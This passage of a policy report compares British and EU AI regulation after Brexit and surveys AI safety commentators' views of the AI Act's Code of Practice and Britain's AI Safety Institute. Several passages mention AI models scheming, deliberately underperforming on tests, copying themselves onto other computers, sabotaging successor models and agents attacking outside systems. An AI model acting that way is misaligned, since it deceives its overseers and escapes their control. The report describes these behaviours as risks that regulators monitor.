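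These writers have different benefits in mind: earlier access to products, more investment, and freedom to build institutions such as AISI. Thomas's claim about access is the easiest to check. Claude 3 Opus was the only top-ranked model that EU users had to wait for. Figueiredo reported that most of the regulatory delays came from the GDPR, which Britain kept. Brexit still played a part. Many American companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's data protection regulator normally takes the lead on them for the whole EU. As a member, Britain would often have had to wait for the Irish regulator, but now its own regulator can decide.

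City AM's most dramatic example works against its argument. The newspaper compared the American order against Anthropic with *Europe 2031*, a scenario in which the United States cuts Europe off from its AI, but the order cut off British users too.

### Does Britain attract more investment?

British companies raise more money than their French and German rivals, according to FF News (2025), which compares venture capital across all sectors. PitchBook's *Q1 2026 European Venture Report* (2026) shows that the six largest deals of the quarter all went to companies that PitchBook classes as AI businesses.

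| | UK | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All venture capital, first half of 2025** | $8 billion | $4.4 billion | $3.2 billion |
| **Europe's six largest deals, first quarter of 2026** | €3.8 billion (three deals) | €2.5 billion (two deals) | €0.9 billion (one deal) |

Britain's lead has since grown. Its share of European venture capital rose from 30% in the first half of 2025 to 39% a year later, according to UKTN's *Record AI investment drives strongest UK startup funding since 2022* (2026). Startups Magazine's *UK tech sector valued at $1.6 trillion* (2026) cites figures from Tech Nation, a network for start-up founders, showing that the British AI sector grew three times as fast as the French one and twice as fast as the German one over the past three years.

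Munchau writes that British AI companies raised €12.6 billion in the first half of 2026, more than all their EU competitors combined, and he credits regulation for this. (The data company Dealroom gives the figure in dollars, so the sum is somewhat smaller.) Another data company, Tracxn, counted $9.6 billion, according to Entrepreneur UK's *UK AI Funding Reaches $9.6 B in H1 2026* (2026). That was 360% more than a year earlier, but the number of deals fell from 74 to 69 (Greenberg, 2026), and the five largest accounted for 84% of the money. The other 64 raised about $1.5 billion. If light regulation were making Britain more attractive to AI companies in general, one would expect more deals, not just a few enormous ones.

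Three of the biggest winners, Isomorphic Labs, Wayve and Nscale, also work in fields that the AI Act hardly regulates. Isomorphic Labs uses AI to discover drugs, which is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Nscale builds data centres, which the Act doesn't cover. Wayve develops self-driving technology, which falls mainly under separate EU law on vehicle approval. Wayve is the best candidate for a Brexit benefit, since Britain can now write its own rules for approving driverless cars, but that has little to do with the AI Act. Munchau's warning that EU rules would make a large part of the recent investment "obsolete" is therefore much too strong.

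British success also predates Brexit. FF News reported in 2025 that the country's start-ups had raised more than $3 billion in every quarter for six and a half years, a run that began about a year before Britain left the EU. Isomorphic Labs grew out of DeepMind, which started in London in 2010 and which Google bought in 2014.

EU law hasn't stopped French and German companies from raising large sums either. The German company NEURA Robotics raised €1.5 billion in March 2026. Unlike most start-ups, the French developer Mistral has to comply with the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. It still raised $1.99 billion in 2025, the largest round for an EU-based AI company that year according to S&P Global (2026), and about $3 billion more in September 2026. Munchau replies that Mistral has scaled back its ambitions and that these sums are tiny beside American spending. Both points are fair,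 but no British company has become a leading independent developer of general models since Brexit, despite Britain's lighter rules.

Neil Ross of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, told MPs that regulation was only a small part of how AI companies choose where to locate, according to the transcript of the European Scrutiny Committee's *Regulating after Brexit* (2023). He thought they came to London mainly for skilled people and strong universities. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, disagreed at the same hearing. He thought Britain needed a credible system of protection if it wanted to lead internationally.

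Regulation could still have influenced some investors. A fund that expects the high-risk rules to hurt European start-ups in 2028 might invest in a British one today. The totals can't show how often this happens, because Britain also differs from France and Germany in language, financial markets and links to American investors. A better test would compare similar companies before and after the Act, especially in fields such as hiring and education.

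Figures on AI use provide even less support for the claim that Brexit has given Britain an advantage. Official surveys in 2025 found that about 23% of British businesses and 20% of EU businesses used AI, but only the British survey includes firms with fewer than ten employees. The differences within the EU are much larger. In 2024, about 28% of Danish firms used AI, 20% of German firms and 10% of French firms, all under the same EU law.

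### Could an EU member have founded AISI?

EU law would not have prevented Britain from setting up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, before the AI Act became law. The Act lets member states research and test models with a developer's agreement, and it leaves national security to them.

France has done something similar as an EU member. The Tony Blair Institute's *Exploring EU-UK Collaboration on AI* (2024) already listed a French counterpart among AISI's partners. In early 2025 the French government founded a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, which coordinates existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency. INESIA is a more modest effort than AISI, but not because of the EU. France also hosted an AI summit that February, so Britain could have held the Bletchley summit from inside the EU.

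AISI's main advantages were money and an early start. In 2024 its budget was twice that of the EU's AI Office, according to the Tony Blair Institute. Brexit may have helped indirectly, by giving ministers a reason to look for a distinctive British role. A government inside the EU might have left the job to Brussels. But these are guesses about what ministers would have wanted, and the law would have allowed Britain to set up AISI even as a member state.

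Cummings thinks Britain's greatest strength is the prime minister's power to close government departments and create new ones overnight, without interference from the courts. That power may well make it easier to build new institutions, but it doesn't come from Brexit. Theresa May used it in July 2016 to create a department for leaving the EU, while Britain was still a member. Andy Burnham used it in the summer of 2026 to dissolve the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as Rothschild & Co's *Growth Equity Update* (2026) noted.

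### What Britain could not have done as a member

EU membership would have ruled out some British policies but not others.

| British policy or proposal | Possible inside the EU? |
|---|---|
| Testing models by agreement through AISI | Yes |
| No legal duties for developers of advanced models | No, since the AI Act would have applied directly from August 2025 |
| Leaving hiring software to existing regulators | Only until December 2027 |
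| Loosening the GDPR's limits on automated decisions | No, a member state can't rewrite the GDPR |
| No general right to mine data for commercial purposes | No, EU law requires one, with an opt-out for copyright owners |
| A British regulator that can halt general-purpose models | Probably not, except on national security grounds, because the Act gives this job to the Commission |

The last row matters for the business committee's proposals. Brexit lets Parliament regulate advanced models more strictly than the EU does, for example by requiring official approval before release. Supporters of Brexit rarely mention this freedom, but people who think the AI Act is too weak may consider it the most valuable one Britain gained.

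In return, Britain gave up its vote on EU laws. The Centre for European Reform's *In the UK's plans for AI, Brussels still looms large* (July 2024) argued that many British AI companies would have to follow the Act anyway and that Britain should try to influence it from outside. British companies could help write the technical standards, because the European bodies responsible for them are open to companies from other countries. Britain could also try to influence the Code of Practice. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the people who led the drafting of its safety chapter, had helped to found AISI. But advising on the details of a law gives Britain much less influence than a vote on whether to pass it.

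If Britain had still been an EU member, its vote could have helped block binding rules for general-purpose models. The French, German and Italian governments jointly opposed such rules in November 2023, but blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments that together represent more than 35% of the EU's population. The three countries had 47% (about 211 million of 450 million people) but were one government short. With Britain, they would have had four governments and 54% of the population (about 280 million of 519 million).

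If Britain had still been a member in late 2023, it might have joined France, Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for advanced models, since Rishi Sunak's government was saying that it was in no rush to regulate. The AI Act might then have no chapter on advanced models, or a much weaker one. But the three governments failed to recruit another member state, though they could have, and in the end they all voted for the Act. Britain might also have settled for concessions.

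The GDPR is firmer evidence of British influence. Ross told the European Scrutiny Committee that Britain had been "very influential" when the EU wrote it. A British member of the European Parliament had helped to keep the "legitimate interests" legal ground that developers now use to justify training on personal data. British influence inside the EU therefore probably did more for AI companies across Europe than most of what Britain has done since leaving.

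Britain's freedom to change its version of the GDPR is also limited in practice. Niestadt (2026), in *EU-UK digital cooperation*, explains that personal data can move freely from the EU to Britain because the Commission considers British protections "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. In December 2025, the Commission renewed this decision until December 2031. If Parliament weakened the law too much, British companies could lose easy access to European data, and for many of them that loss would outweigh the benefit of looser rules.

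The Centre for European Reform, which generally favours close ties with the EU, saw a benefit in not copying the Act's rules on uses of AI, because relying on existing laws could make Britain a better place to try out new products. This is probably the best argument for a Brexit advantage, but it depends on future differences between British and EU rules. The EU's high-risk rules don't apply yet, so start-ups in Paris have so far been nearly as free of them as those in London.

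### Data mining, computing power and electricity

Copyright law restricts AI developers more in Britain than in the EU, despite expectations that Brexit would make Britain more agile. Developers need to copy and analyse large amounts of text, a practice known as text and data mining. EU law allows this for commercial purposes unless the copyright owner objects, which a website can do in machine-readable form. British law allows it only for non-commercial research.

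Anand Menon argues in another City AM article, *Data mining exposes the tension between EU alignment and AI ambition*, that Britain has drifted while the EU reached a decision. In 2022 ministers proposed an even broader right to mine data, with no opt-out for owners, but they dropped the plan after protests from the creative industries and have been consulting ever since. Menon thinks the uncertainty favours large companies, which can afford lawyers and private licensing deals.

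Brexit directly caused this difference. The EU's rule comes from a 2019 directive that Britain voted for as a member. In January 2020, days before leaving, the government said it would not put the directive into law. Musicians and publishers may be glad of that decision, but it left British AI developers with less freedom in this area than they would have had inside the EU.

Computing power and electricity are probably bigger obstacles than any of these laws. City AM's June article admits that Britain has "a huge amount of catching up to do" on both. Ross had warned MPs three years earlier that data centres need power, land and planning permission, and that Britain was moving very slowly. British industry pays some of the highest electricity prices in the developed world, more than its French and German competitors. Brexit is not the main cause of these problems, and being outside the EU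 doesn't solve them.

Leaving the EU made shared research harder for a time, and Britain is now paying to regain some of the benefits of membership. It did not join Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, until January 2024, three years after it began. In May 2024 it joined the EU's supercomputing partnership, which gave its researchers access to some of Europe's most powerful machines. Niestadt adds that the University of Edinburgh plans to host a local branch of the EU's network of "AI factories", which offer computing power and support to companies and researchers.

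### The reset with the EU

The Labour government has been repairing relations with the EU since it took office in 2024, a policy it calls the "reset". In March 2026 the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, said Britain wanted to follow EU business rules more closely while staying outside the single market and the customs union, according to Reuters' *Reeves says Britain to align more with EU rules in bid for growth* (2026). According to Menon's account of the speech, she also wanted to keep autonomy in strategically important areas and singled out AI.

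Britain has agreed to "dynamic alignment" with the EU in some areas, mainly food, plant and animal health. This means changing its rules whenever the EU changes its own. If the EU lowers the amount of a pesticide it allows on apples, British growers will have to meet the new limit too. Britain can comment on proposed rules early on, but it has no vote. Edelman Global Advisory's *UK–EU Relations* explains that an independent panel settles disputes and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on EU law. The agreement to link the two carbon markets also ties Britain to EU rules. The two sides have also been negotiating British participation in the EU electricity market. If that lowered prices, it might help data centres more than a change in AI law would.

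None of these agreements covers AI, but in the spring of 2026 technology ministers feared that a later one might. *UK Tech Ministers Opposing Government Plans to Align with EU AI Rules* (Chandler, 2026) describes a leaked plan for a law that would let the government adopt EU rules without full parliamentary approval. "The biggest concern by far is AI regulation," an unnamed source told the Financial Times, as quoted in City AM's *Starmer's Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation*. Sources defending Britain's lighter approach also made the fairly cautious claim that it was "seen to have attracted investment".

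If Britain had aligned with the AI Act in 2025, it would have had to follow the EU's timetable without a vote on it. British companies would have prepared for high-risk rules due in August 2026, but six days before those rules were due to apply, the EU postponed them to December 2027.

The officials also feared losing their "freedom to flex" between Brussels and Washington. They worried that Britain might have to apply the EU's "Made in Europe" rules, which favour local suppliers in public contracts and could shut out American technology companies. Chandler points out that the main draft law behind these rules excluded AI and other digital technologies.

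The freedom to deal with Washington alone has also proved less useful than ministers hoped. In September 2025 Britain signed a technology agreement with the United States that promised joint AI research and common standards, and companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. By October 2026 the agreement had only partly recovered from disputes over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). France, Italy and Spain have similar taxes, so Britain could have had the tax dispute as an EU member too.

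On 20 November 2026 Burnham met EU leaders in Brussels. They completed the deals on food and carbon markets and promised more cooperation on AI before Britain takes over the G20 presidency, according to *FAQ* (Edwicker, 2026), a summary for the pro-EU campaign group Best for Britain. They also plan to launch a "Digital Partnership" in early 2027, which could cover AI safety, but its details are still open. The leaders' statement refers to "safeguarding our regulatory autonomy", according to *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (Shepherd, 2026). Britain has not agreed to follow the AI Act, apart from the separate decision on Northern Ireland. AISI and the AI Office already work together on safety without common rules.

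Relations remain difficult in other areas. Two days before the summit, negotiators removed the term "trusted partnership" from the draft statement, which suggested that talks on treating British suppliers as European were going badly (The Straits Times' *Britain, EU drop 'trusted partnership' term from summit draft* (2026)). Euronews' *Brexit reset or Brexit rethink?* (2026) concluded that the summit had showed the limits of negotiating one deal at a time.

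Burnham has suggested that Britain might one day rejoin the EU. Munchau is right that it would then have to accept the AI Act in full, perhaps after a transition period. The Commission would supervise developers of advanced models in Britain, and the British Parliament could no longer write its own law for them. But rejoining would take years, and the EU, which has already amended the Act once, could amend it again by then. Britain would also get back its vote on any later changes.

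## What do AI safety commentators think of the EU's approach?

AI safety commentators mostly support the EU's rules for advanced models, though few are enthusiastic about the rest of the AI Act. They disagree about how much those rules can achieve when the leading developers are American and a company may never sell its most dangerous model.

### A few articles in a long law

In late 2023, many people who worried about catastrophic risks wanted the AI Act to cover every sufficiently capable general-purpose model, including open-source ones, and to put extra limits on the most powerful. They feared it would do neither, because France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules.

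The provisional deal on the AI Act, reached on 8 December 2023, came as a relief to AI safety commentators. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, noted in *Progress on the EU AI Act* that some AI start-ups had lobbied against regulating the underlying models at all. Fox (2023), in *Base model regulation in the AI Act*, called the deal the right step because it would impose binding rules on developers instead of a voluntary commitment, but also saw gaps in it. For a while, nobody outside the talks knew how far the deal exempted open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, celebrated a press report of broad exemptions. The reported exemptions alarmed safety advocates because anyone can strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. The final Act applies the duties on systemic risk to open models too.

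Most of the Act still deals with ordinary uses such as hiring and exams. The people who apply it inside companies are often privacy lawyers and compliance officers, who tend to assess AI risk by finding out what a system is for and putting it in the right legal category. Safety researchers are more likely to ask whether a model would deceive its testers. A company could therefore have a large AI compliance department where nobody has thought about loss of control.

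Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act briefly mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A post on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who fear an AI catastrophe write, presented this as a major victory that many in the field had missed. Calling it "major" seems too strong, because a recital creates no duties by itself. An annex requires developers of models with systemic risk to document how they adapted a model, "including alignment and fine-tuning", but this could mean little more than describing the last stages of training. The recital is more useful for interpreting the Act. The AI Office could cite it if a developer argued that loss of control was science fiction and outside the law.

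### Why they welcomed the Code

The Code of Practice impressed safety commentators more than the Act did. Before the Code, the leading developers' safety policies were promises that only the companies themselves enforced. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario about very rapid progress, reviewed this history in a 2025 essay on how far the Code prepares the world for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and other companies followed, but xAI, the developer of Grok, had no official policy until the summer of 2025. Even Anthropic, which AI Futures thinks takes its policy relatively seriously, had already backed away from one of its original commitments.

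The Code also covers more risks than any company's policy did at the time. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, compared the Code with existing company policies. It requires companies to consider both manipulation, which Anthropic's policy did not address, and loss of control, which Meta's left out.

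Papadatos considers risk modelling another major advance. Most companies tested whether a model had a dangerous ability and compared the result with a threshold. Under the Code, they must also work out how the ability could lead to harm. For a biological weapon, this could mean listing the steps from choosing a pathogen to releasing it, then estimating how much the model helps with each step, how many people might try, and how often the safeguards would stop them. The estimates will be rough, but unlike a score on a biology test, they should show a company where a safeguard would do the most good.

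AI Futures puts more weight on what regulators learn. Developers must forecast when their models will reach the next level of risk, give their reasons, and share the forecasts with the AI Office. They must name the kinds of attackers they aim to keep out and explain why their security is good enough. They must also look for signs that a model is scheming (hiding its real aims) or deliberately doing badly on a test. Incident reports could matter most, since officials have no obvious way to learn that a model has copied itself onto other computers unless its developer tells them.

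In some cases, the Code gives companies about three extra weeks after release to report on a new model. AI Futures thinks this is good because, if a launch had to wait for the report, the company would press its safety staff to write something short and hasty.

Since officials couldn't write a fixed standard for a technology that changes every few months, the Code requires much of this work to be "at least state-of-the-art". AI Futures hopes that an improvement at one company will oblige the others to catch up. This could work well for testing methods, which companies and researchers often publish. It would work less well for areas like security, where a company may not know what its competitors do. It also depends on at least one company being willing to improve first.

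The experts who drafted the safety chapter, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, were the most enthusiastic. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called it "the best framework of its kind in the world". Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, presented it as a possible global standard in an August 2025 talk, *The EU Code of Practice*. The drafters were praising their own work, and Papadatos had sent in comments during the drafting. But AI Futures, which wants far more drastic measures, also called the Code "a win for humanity".

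Industry was divided. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* reported that a trade association for technology companies called the Code's burden disproportionate, while the French developer Mistral planned to sign and described the rules as "manageable". Mistral is much smaller than Google or OpenAI, so its position made it harder for them to argue that the Code was too burdensome.

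### Is it mostly paperwork?

Before the Code was ready, critics on LessWrong complained that the Act mainly required developers to write documents similar to those Anthropic and OpenAI already produced. The Act set no technical benchmarks for a safe model and reserved no money for research on alignment or on how models work internally, although such research might improve safety more than another report would.

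The Center for AI Safety, in *EU Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, presented the Code as a response to the ambiguity of the AI Act's safety duties. According to AI Futures, a company can't satisfy the Code with a few cheap question-and-answer tests, because it also requires open-ended work such as uplift studies of the kind AISI runs. But there is still no pass mark, so the Code resolves only part of the ambiguity.

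Papadatos would eventually like regulators to set a limit on AI risk, as they do in aviation. The American regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which a single aircraft would take about 114,000 years of nonstop flying to reach. Papadatos concedes that nobody can yet set such limits for every AI risk.

Early evidence on the quality of developers' documents is discouraging. AIAL found that their training data summaries were often vague or missing. Those summaries concern copyright and data more than catastrophe, and the safety reports may be much better. Hardly anyone outside the companies and the AI Office can check, because the Code requires developers to publish summaries of the safety reports only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Papadatos described publication as a general duty, but AI Futures read the text more accurately and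 criticized the Code for lacking one.

### Staff, secret models and fines

The AI Office needs people who can tell a good safety report from a bad one. In 2024, after the Council approved the AI Act, the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations warned in *The EU AI Act* that the law could become a "paper tiger". It wrote that private companies offered up to ten times what the AI Office paid for technical work, and that the new office looked like existing Commission units under another name.

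The chairs made a similar complaint a year later. They thought the Commission had hired excellent people but far too few, and backed a proposal for 100 staff in the safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act. They recommended copying AISI, which paid technical staff far more than usual government salaries, hired them quickly and sent recruiters to California. They also noticed that the office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to track where the technology was heading.

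According to the official who spoke to Soares, the office has 38 people working on AI safety, a little over a third of the first target. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus has meanwhile expanded the office's enforcement role.

More staff would not help the office oversee models it doesn't know about. AI Futures and Papadatos both see models that companies use only internally as a serious gap, because the Act regulates models on the EU market. A developer could use a powerful model for its own AI research for a year without selling it. If the model were secretly misaligned, it could sabotage the next model, and the developer would have no duty to report to Brussels.

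The gap is narrower for models that a company intends to sell, because the Code requires lighter tests at several points during development. AI Futures also thinks the office might guess from a developer's forecasts that it has a secret model. But California's law deals with the problem more directly by requiring regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test environment, made the problem less theoretical.

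Whistleblowers could reveal what the reports leave out. AI Futures regretted that the Act gave them no new protection, and the chairs asked the AI Office to set up its own whistleblowing channel. The office opened one in November 2025, and the EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the Act since August 2026.

Papadatos also doubts that the fines are large enough. Many leading developers spent far more than they earned in 2025, so they might treat a fine of 3% of turnover as another cost of doing business. That is plausible, but the Commission can also take a model off the European market, which would cost most companies much more.

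*From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025), a policy brief for the think tank Interface, argues that the Code's success depends on political will and the capacity to enforce it. Papadatos agrees. The Commission has been willing to ask OpenAI and Anthropic awkward questions, but it has not yet had to decide whether to punish a large American company under the AI Act.

### Could the high-risk rules sink the rest?

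Some people who want strict rules for advanced models think other parts of the Act do real harm. In *Let Europeans use AI*, written before the EU adopted the Omnibus, Grimm imagines a mathematics teacher who builds a tool over a weekend in the spring of 2028. Pupils take a short quiz each week, and the tool gives them homework at the right level. Grimm built a version in 20 minutes.

Because the tool evaluates pupils and steers their learning, the Act would probably class it as high-risk. The teacher would have to read the official guidance, set up a risk management system, meet data requirements and register the tool in an EU database. At a public school, somebody would also have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. Grimm's other examples are an electrician whose software assigns employees to jobs, and a small water company that uses AI to prevent burst pipes.

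Grimm's main point is that legislators wrote a list of sensitive uses on the assumption that companies would develop AI products slowly and in modest numbers. If anyone can make one in an afternoon, Europeans could trigger the high-risk rules thousands of times a week. National authorities couldn't keep track of every case, so Grimm expects them to enforce the rules selectively, probably against unpopular foreign companies. Grimm also expects the small risk of a huge fine to discourage investment, and would rather let people experiment and have national governments step in where the harm outweighs the benefit.

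Some of the examples are weaker than others. The Act covers software that assigns work based on people's behaviour or personal traits, so a tool that only checked which electrician was free would probably fall outside it. A reader of Grimm's essay pointed out that the teacher's tool might not count either if AI had written the program but played no part in running it. Another reader objected that a tool used by millions of children deserves some care, and that each of the required steps is reasonable. That may be true for a company selling to thousands of schools, but it is a weak argument for one teacher with 25 pupils. The Omnibus wouldn't help the teacher, because the postponed rules start in December 2027, a few months before the scene takes place.

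Waiting for harm also has a drawback that Grimm gives little attention. People rarely find out that a hiring program has unfairly rejected them, so governments could wait a long time for evidence that they should intervene.

Yet Grimm wants to keep the rules for the most powerful models. These rules apply to very few companies and deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Grimm fears that frustration with the high-risk rules will build until politicians cut the good parts of the Act along with the bad. Grimm suspects that safety advocates keep quiet about the high-risk rules because they worry that reopening any of the law would endanger the chapter they care about, but argues that they would have more credibility with other groups if they helped remove the unworkable parts.

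The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, takes a different view. In *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards* (2025), the institute's head of EU policy, Risto Uuk, and the venture capitalist Sten Tamkivi agree that bureaucracy holds back European start-ups but treat this as a separate problem from AI regulation. That is convincing for the AI Act's chapter on advanced models, which hardly affects start-ups, but less convincing for small companies in education or recruitment.

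So far, legislators have kept the two apart. Cooley confirms that the Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Grimm's warning could still come true, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules but kept the uses and most of the duties that Grimm objects to. The same argument is likely to return before December 2027.

### Does Europe matter if the developers are American?

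People concerned with catastrophic risk were arguing about the EU's approach well before the AI Act was finalized. They have limited time and money, and some thought anyone who wanted to influence AI policy should go to Washington.

The case for Europe starts with its market, which accounts for about 17% of the world economy. Developers will accept a lot of regulation before leaving a market that large, and rules about training are the most likely to spread through the Brussels effect. Regulators elsewhere might also defer to the AI Office's judgement of a particular model, much as many countries rely on the American drug regulator, even if their parliaments never copy the Act. And if the United States and China ever negotiate over AI, the EU could help bring them together.

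Each person working on AI safety may also have more influence in Europe. Few members of the committees that write technical standards work on catastrophic risk, so one expert can make a difference. Safety experts also helped lead the work on the Code, whose safety chapter had nine chairs and vice-chairs, including Bengio, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and one of AISI's founders. Such people have probably not had as much say over the details of any other binding law on advanced AI.

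*Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes*, Michael Aird's post on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, collects arguments including that people could gain skills and contacts in Brussels that would help them elsewhere. But Aird did not want to shift more effort to the EU and thought it was probably getting enough attention already.

AI Futures makes the most detailed case against relying on Europe. It accepts that companies have good reason to obey the EU now, but expects this to change as they get close to AGI. It predicts that the newest models will become much more expensive to run without being much better at everyday tasks, making them less attractive to sell, and that companies will want their chips for AI systems that do research. Companies would then release fewer of their best models, in Europe or anywhere else, and the AI Office would receive fewer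 reports.

The way the EU calculates fines makes this worse. The maximum is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher:

| Turnover in the previous year | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million |
| €200 million | €15 million |

A company that stopped selling its models to focus on research would face a lower maximum fine after a year. It could also refuse to pay, cite American national security, or leave the EU. AI Futures adds that the EU has less than 7% of the world's AI computing power, so developers don't depend on European data centres. It concludes that only a company's home government can fully enforce rules on it.

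Even then, AI Futures doesn't think the Code would have been pointless. A company that has hired a safety team and improved its security will probably keep both. The documents it wrote for the AI Office would also be ready if the American government suddenly needed them.

Another post on the forum, *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories*, argues that the EU's influence depends largely on how AI develops. If progress comes through products that people buy, the EU's large market gives it real influence for years. If one company makes a sudden leap inside its own data centres, European rules may have little effect when they matter most.

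The events of 2026 support both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code and handed over documents when the AI Office asked, so the sceptics on LessWrong who had predicted that the EU's rules would hardly affect such companies were at least partly wrong. But the office was still asking questions months after the incidents, while the American government had Fable 5 switched off within hours. AISI's warning in November that companies are using AI to build their next models also fits what AI Futures feared. However, AI Futures may underestimate how much the developers need customers. Computing power is extremely expensive, and investors will be more willing to fund it if a company's sales are growing, including in Europe.

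### Which predictions held?

In 2023 and 2024 commentators mainly debated whether the Act covered advanced models and what it left out. By the summer of 2025 they could judge the Code, and most became more positive. In 2026 their attention moved to whether the Commission would use its powers.

| Prediction | Who made it | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk systems would be late | Centre for Future Generations, 2024 | Correct; the EU postponed the rules |
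| The AI Office would be short of technical staff | Centre for Future Generations, 2024 | Largely correct |
| Oversight of advanced models would rest on the companies' own reports | Centre for Future Generations, 2024 | Partly wrong; the Code added outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Companies would have strong reasons to sign the Code | AI Frontiers, 2025 | Mostly correct, though Meta refused and xAI signed only one chapter |
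| Anger at the high-risk rules could bring down the rules on advanced models | Grimm | Has not happened |
| Developers would release fewer of their best models as they approached AGI | AI Futures, 2025 | Too early to say |

Papadatos was right about signing but gave a wrong reason, that signatories would get a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. The Code does not provide one.

The Centre for Future Generations was also right about how quickly the law would become outdated. It thought the Act's approach, which corrects problems after companies report on themselves, would probably be enough for the models of 2024, which were fragile and bad at long tasks. For the next generation, it wanted compulsory outside checks before training and before release. It feared that the new models would arrive before the rules, but the rules began to apply five days before OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August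 2025. Two years after the think tank's warning, AI agents were breaking into outside organisations, and EU law still required no outside check before training.

The think tank called the computing threshold of 10^25 operations imperfect but the best method available. The threshold has held up less well than it expected. In 2025 the chairs said they had written the safety chapter for only five to fifteen companies, and that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. They asked the Commission to raise it or find a better measure. AI Futures agreed, arguing that supervising companies well behind the leaders would burden them without making anyone much safer. The Omnibus did not change the threshold.

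The prediction about fewer releases is the hardest to judge. Anthropic and OpenAI still sold very capable models to the public in 2026, but they limited some of the strongest to selected organisations. That looks like what AI Futures described, but Anthropic held back Mythos because of its hacking ability, not to save chips for research. For the AI Office, the reason may matter less than whether giving a model to a few partners counts as putting it on the EU market.

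## What do AI safety commentators think of the British and American approaches?

AI safety commentators generally admire Britain's AISI, but many want legislation to back it. They have mostly supported American state AI laws as a modest start. The federal intervention against Anthropic in June 2026 was awkward for them because officials used a power that many of them want the government to have, but had published no rules for using it.

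### Is a good testing body enough?

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call AISI "highly effective". Its testers have found dozens of weaknesses in models before release, and it has recruited skilled technical staff for less than private companies pay. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in the spring of 2026.

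The British approach also has admirers outside the AI safety community. In *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*, Olson (2026) argues that AI badly needs government oversight and that Britain is better placed than the United States to provide it. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) similarly argues that governing the most powerful systems depends on the kind of technical credibility AISI has. Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, thinks London is the best place for an independent review when the next AI crisis comes, because both Washington and Brussels respect AISI. Granados Hernández holds a Google policy fellowship, and Google is one of the companies AISI tests.

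Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI, has concluded that Britain needs no AI law. "The right thing to do here is not to regulate," he said in November 2025, as quoted in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (Olson, 2025). His reason was that companies like OpenAI were working well with the testers in London. Sunak had recently become an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, and his former chief of staff, Lord Booth-Smith, now runs Anthropic's policy work in Europe, according to the witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

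Sunak's argument still has some force. A tester who finds a flaw can tell the company the same day, and the company can often fix it before release. A regulator may need to gather evidence, hear the company's side and defend its decision in court. The EU's AI Office has far stronger legal powers than AISI, but there is more public evidence of AISI getting companies to fix specific safeguards.

Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who co-wrote a 2017 review of AI for the British government, gave another reason for patience. She told MPs in April 2026 that nobody yet knew how to measure which models were fit for release, according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). She called AISI the best institute of its kind in the world. But she described the market as a "wild west" in which companies could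 release anything, and compared this to an experiment that nobody could undo.

Hall thought there was time to develop proper measurements, partly because she distrusted the companies' warnings. She said Anthropic was crying wolf about Mythos, much as OpenAI had in 2019 when it called an early model too dangerous to release. Her suspicion of marketing was reasonable, but her belief that there was time looks weaker now, because within six months AI agents had attacked government systems in several countries.

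In September, the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. AISI regained access after 17 days. The episode is the strongest evidence against relying on AISI alone, because it showed that a foreign government could tell companies not to cooperate, in addition to the risk British officials had already worried about, that companies might not cooperate anyway.

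A British law might not have prevented this, since the companies would still have wanted to please the White House. But it could have made them postpone their British launches until AISI had finished its tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest another remedy, making AISI less dependent on early access. AISI could help British testing companies win work on critical infrastructure, and could research how to trace AI agents or verify what developers are doing. This work would be useful, but private testers, like AISI, can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer hands it over.

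### Who should be able to stop a model?

Ritchie, a Labour supporter who has written on British AI regulation before, makes a detailed case for a British law in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Ritchie compares AISI to the world's best fire alarm in a building that still needs sprinklers and fire exits. AISI can warn a developer or the government about a dangerous model but can't do anything else about it.

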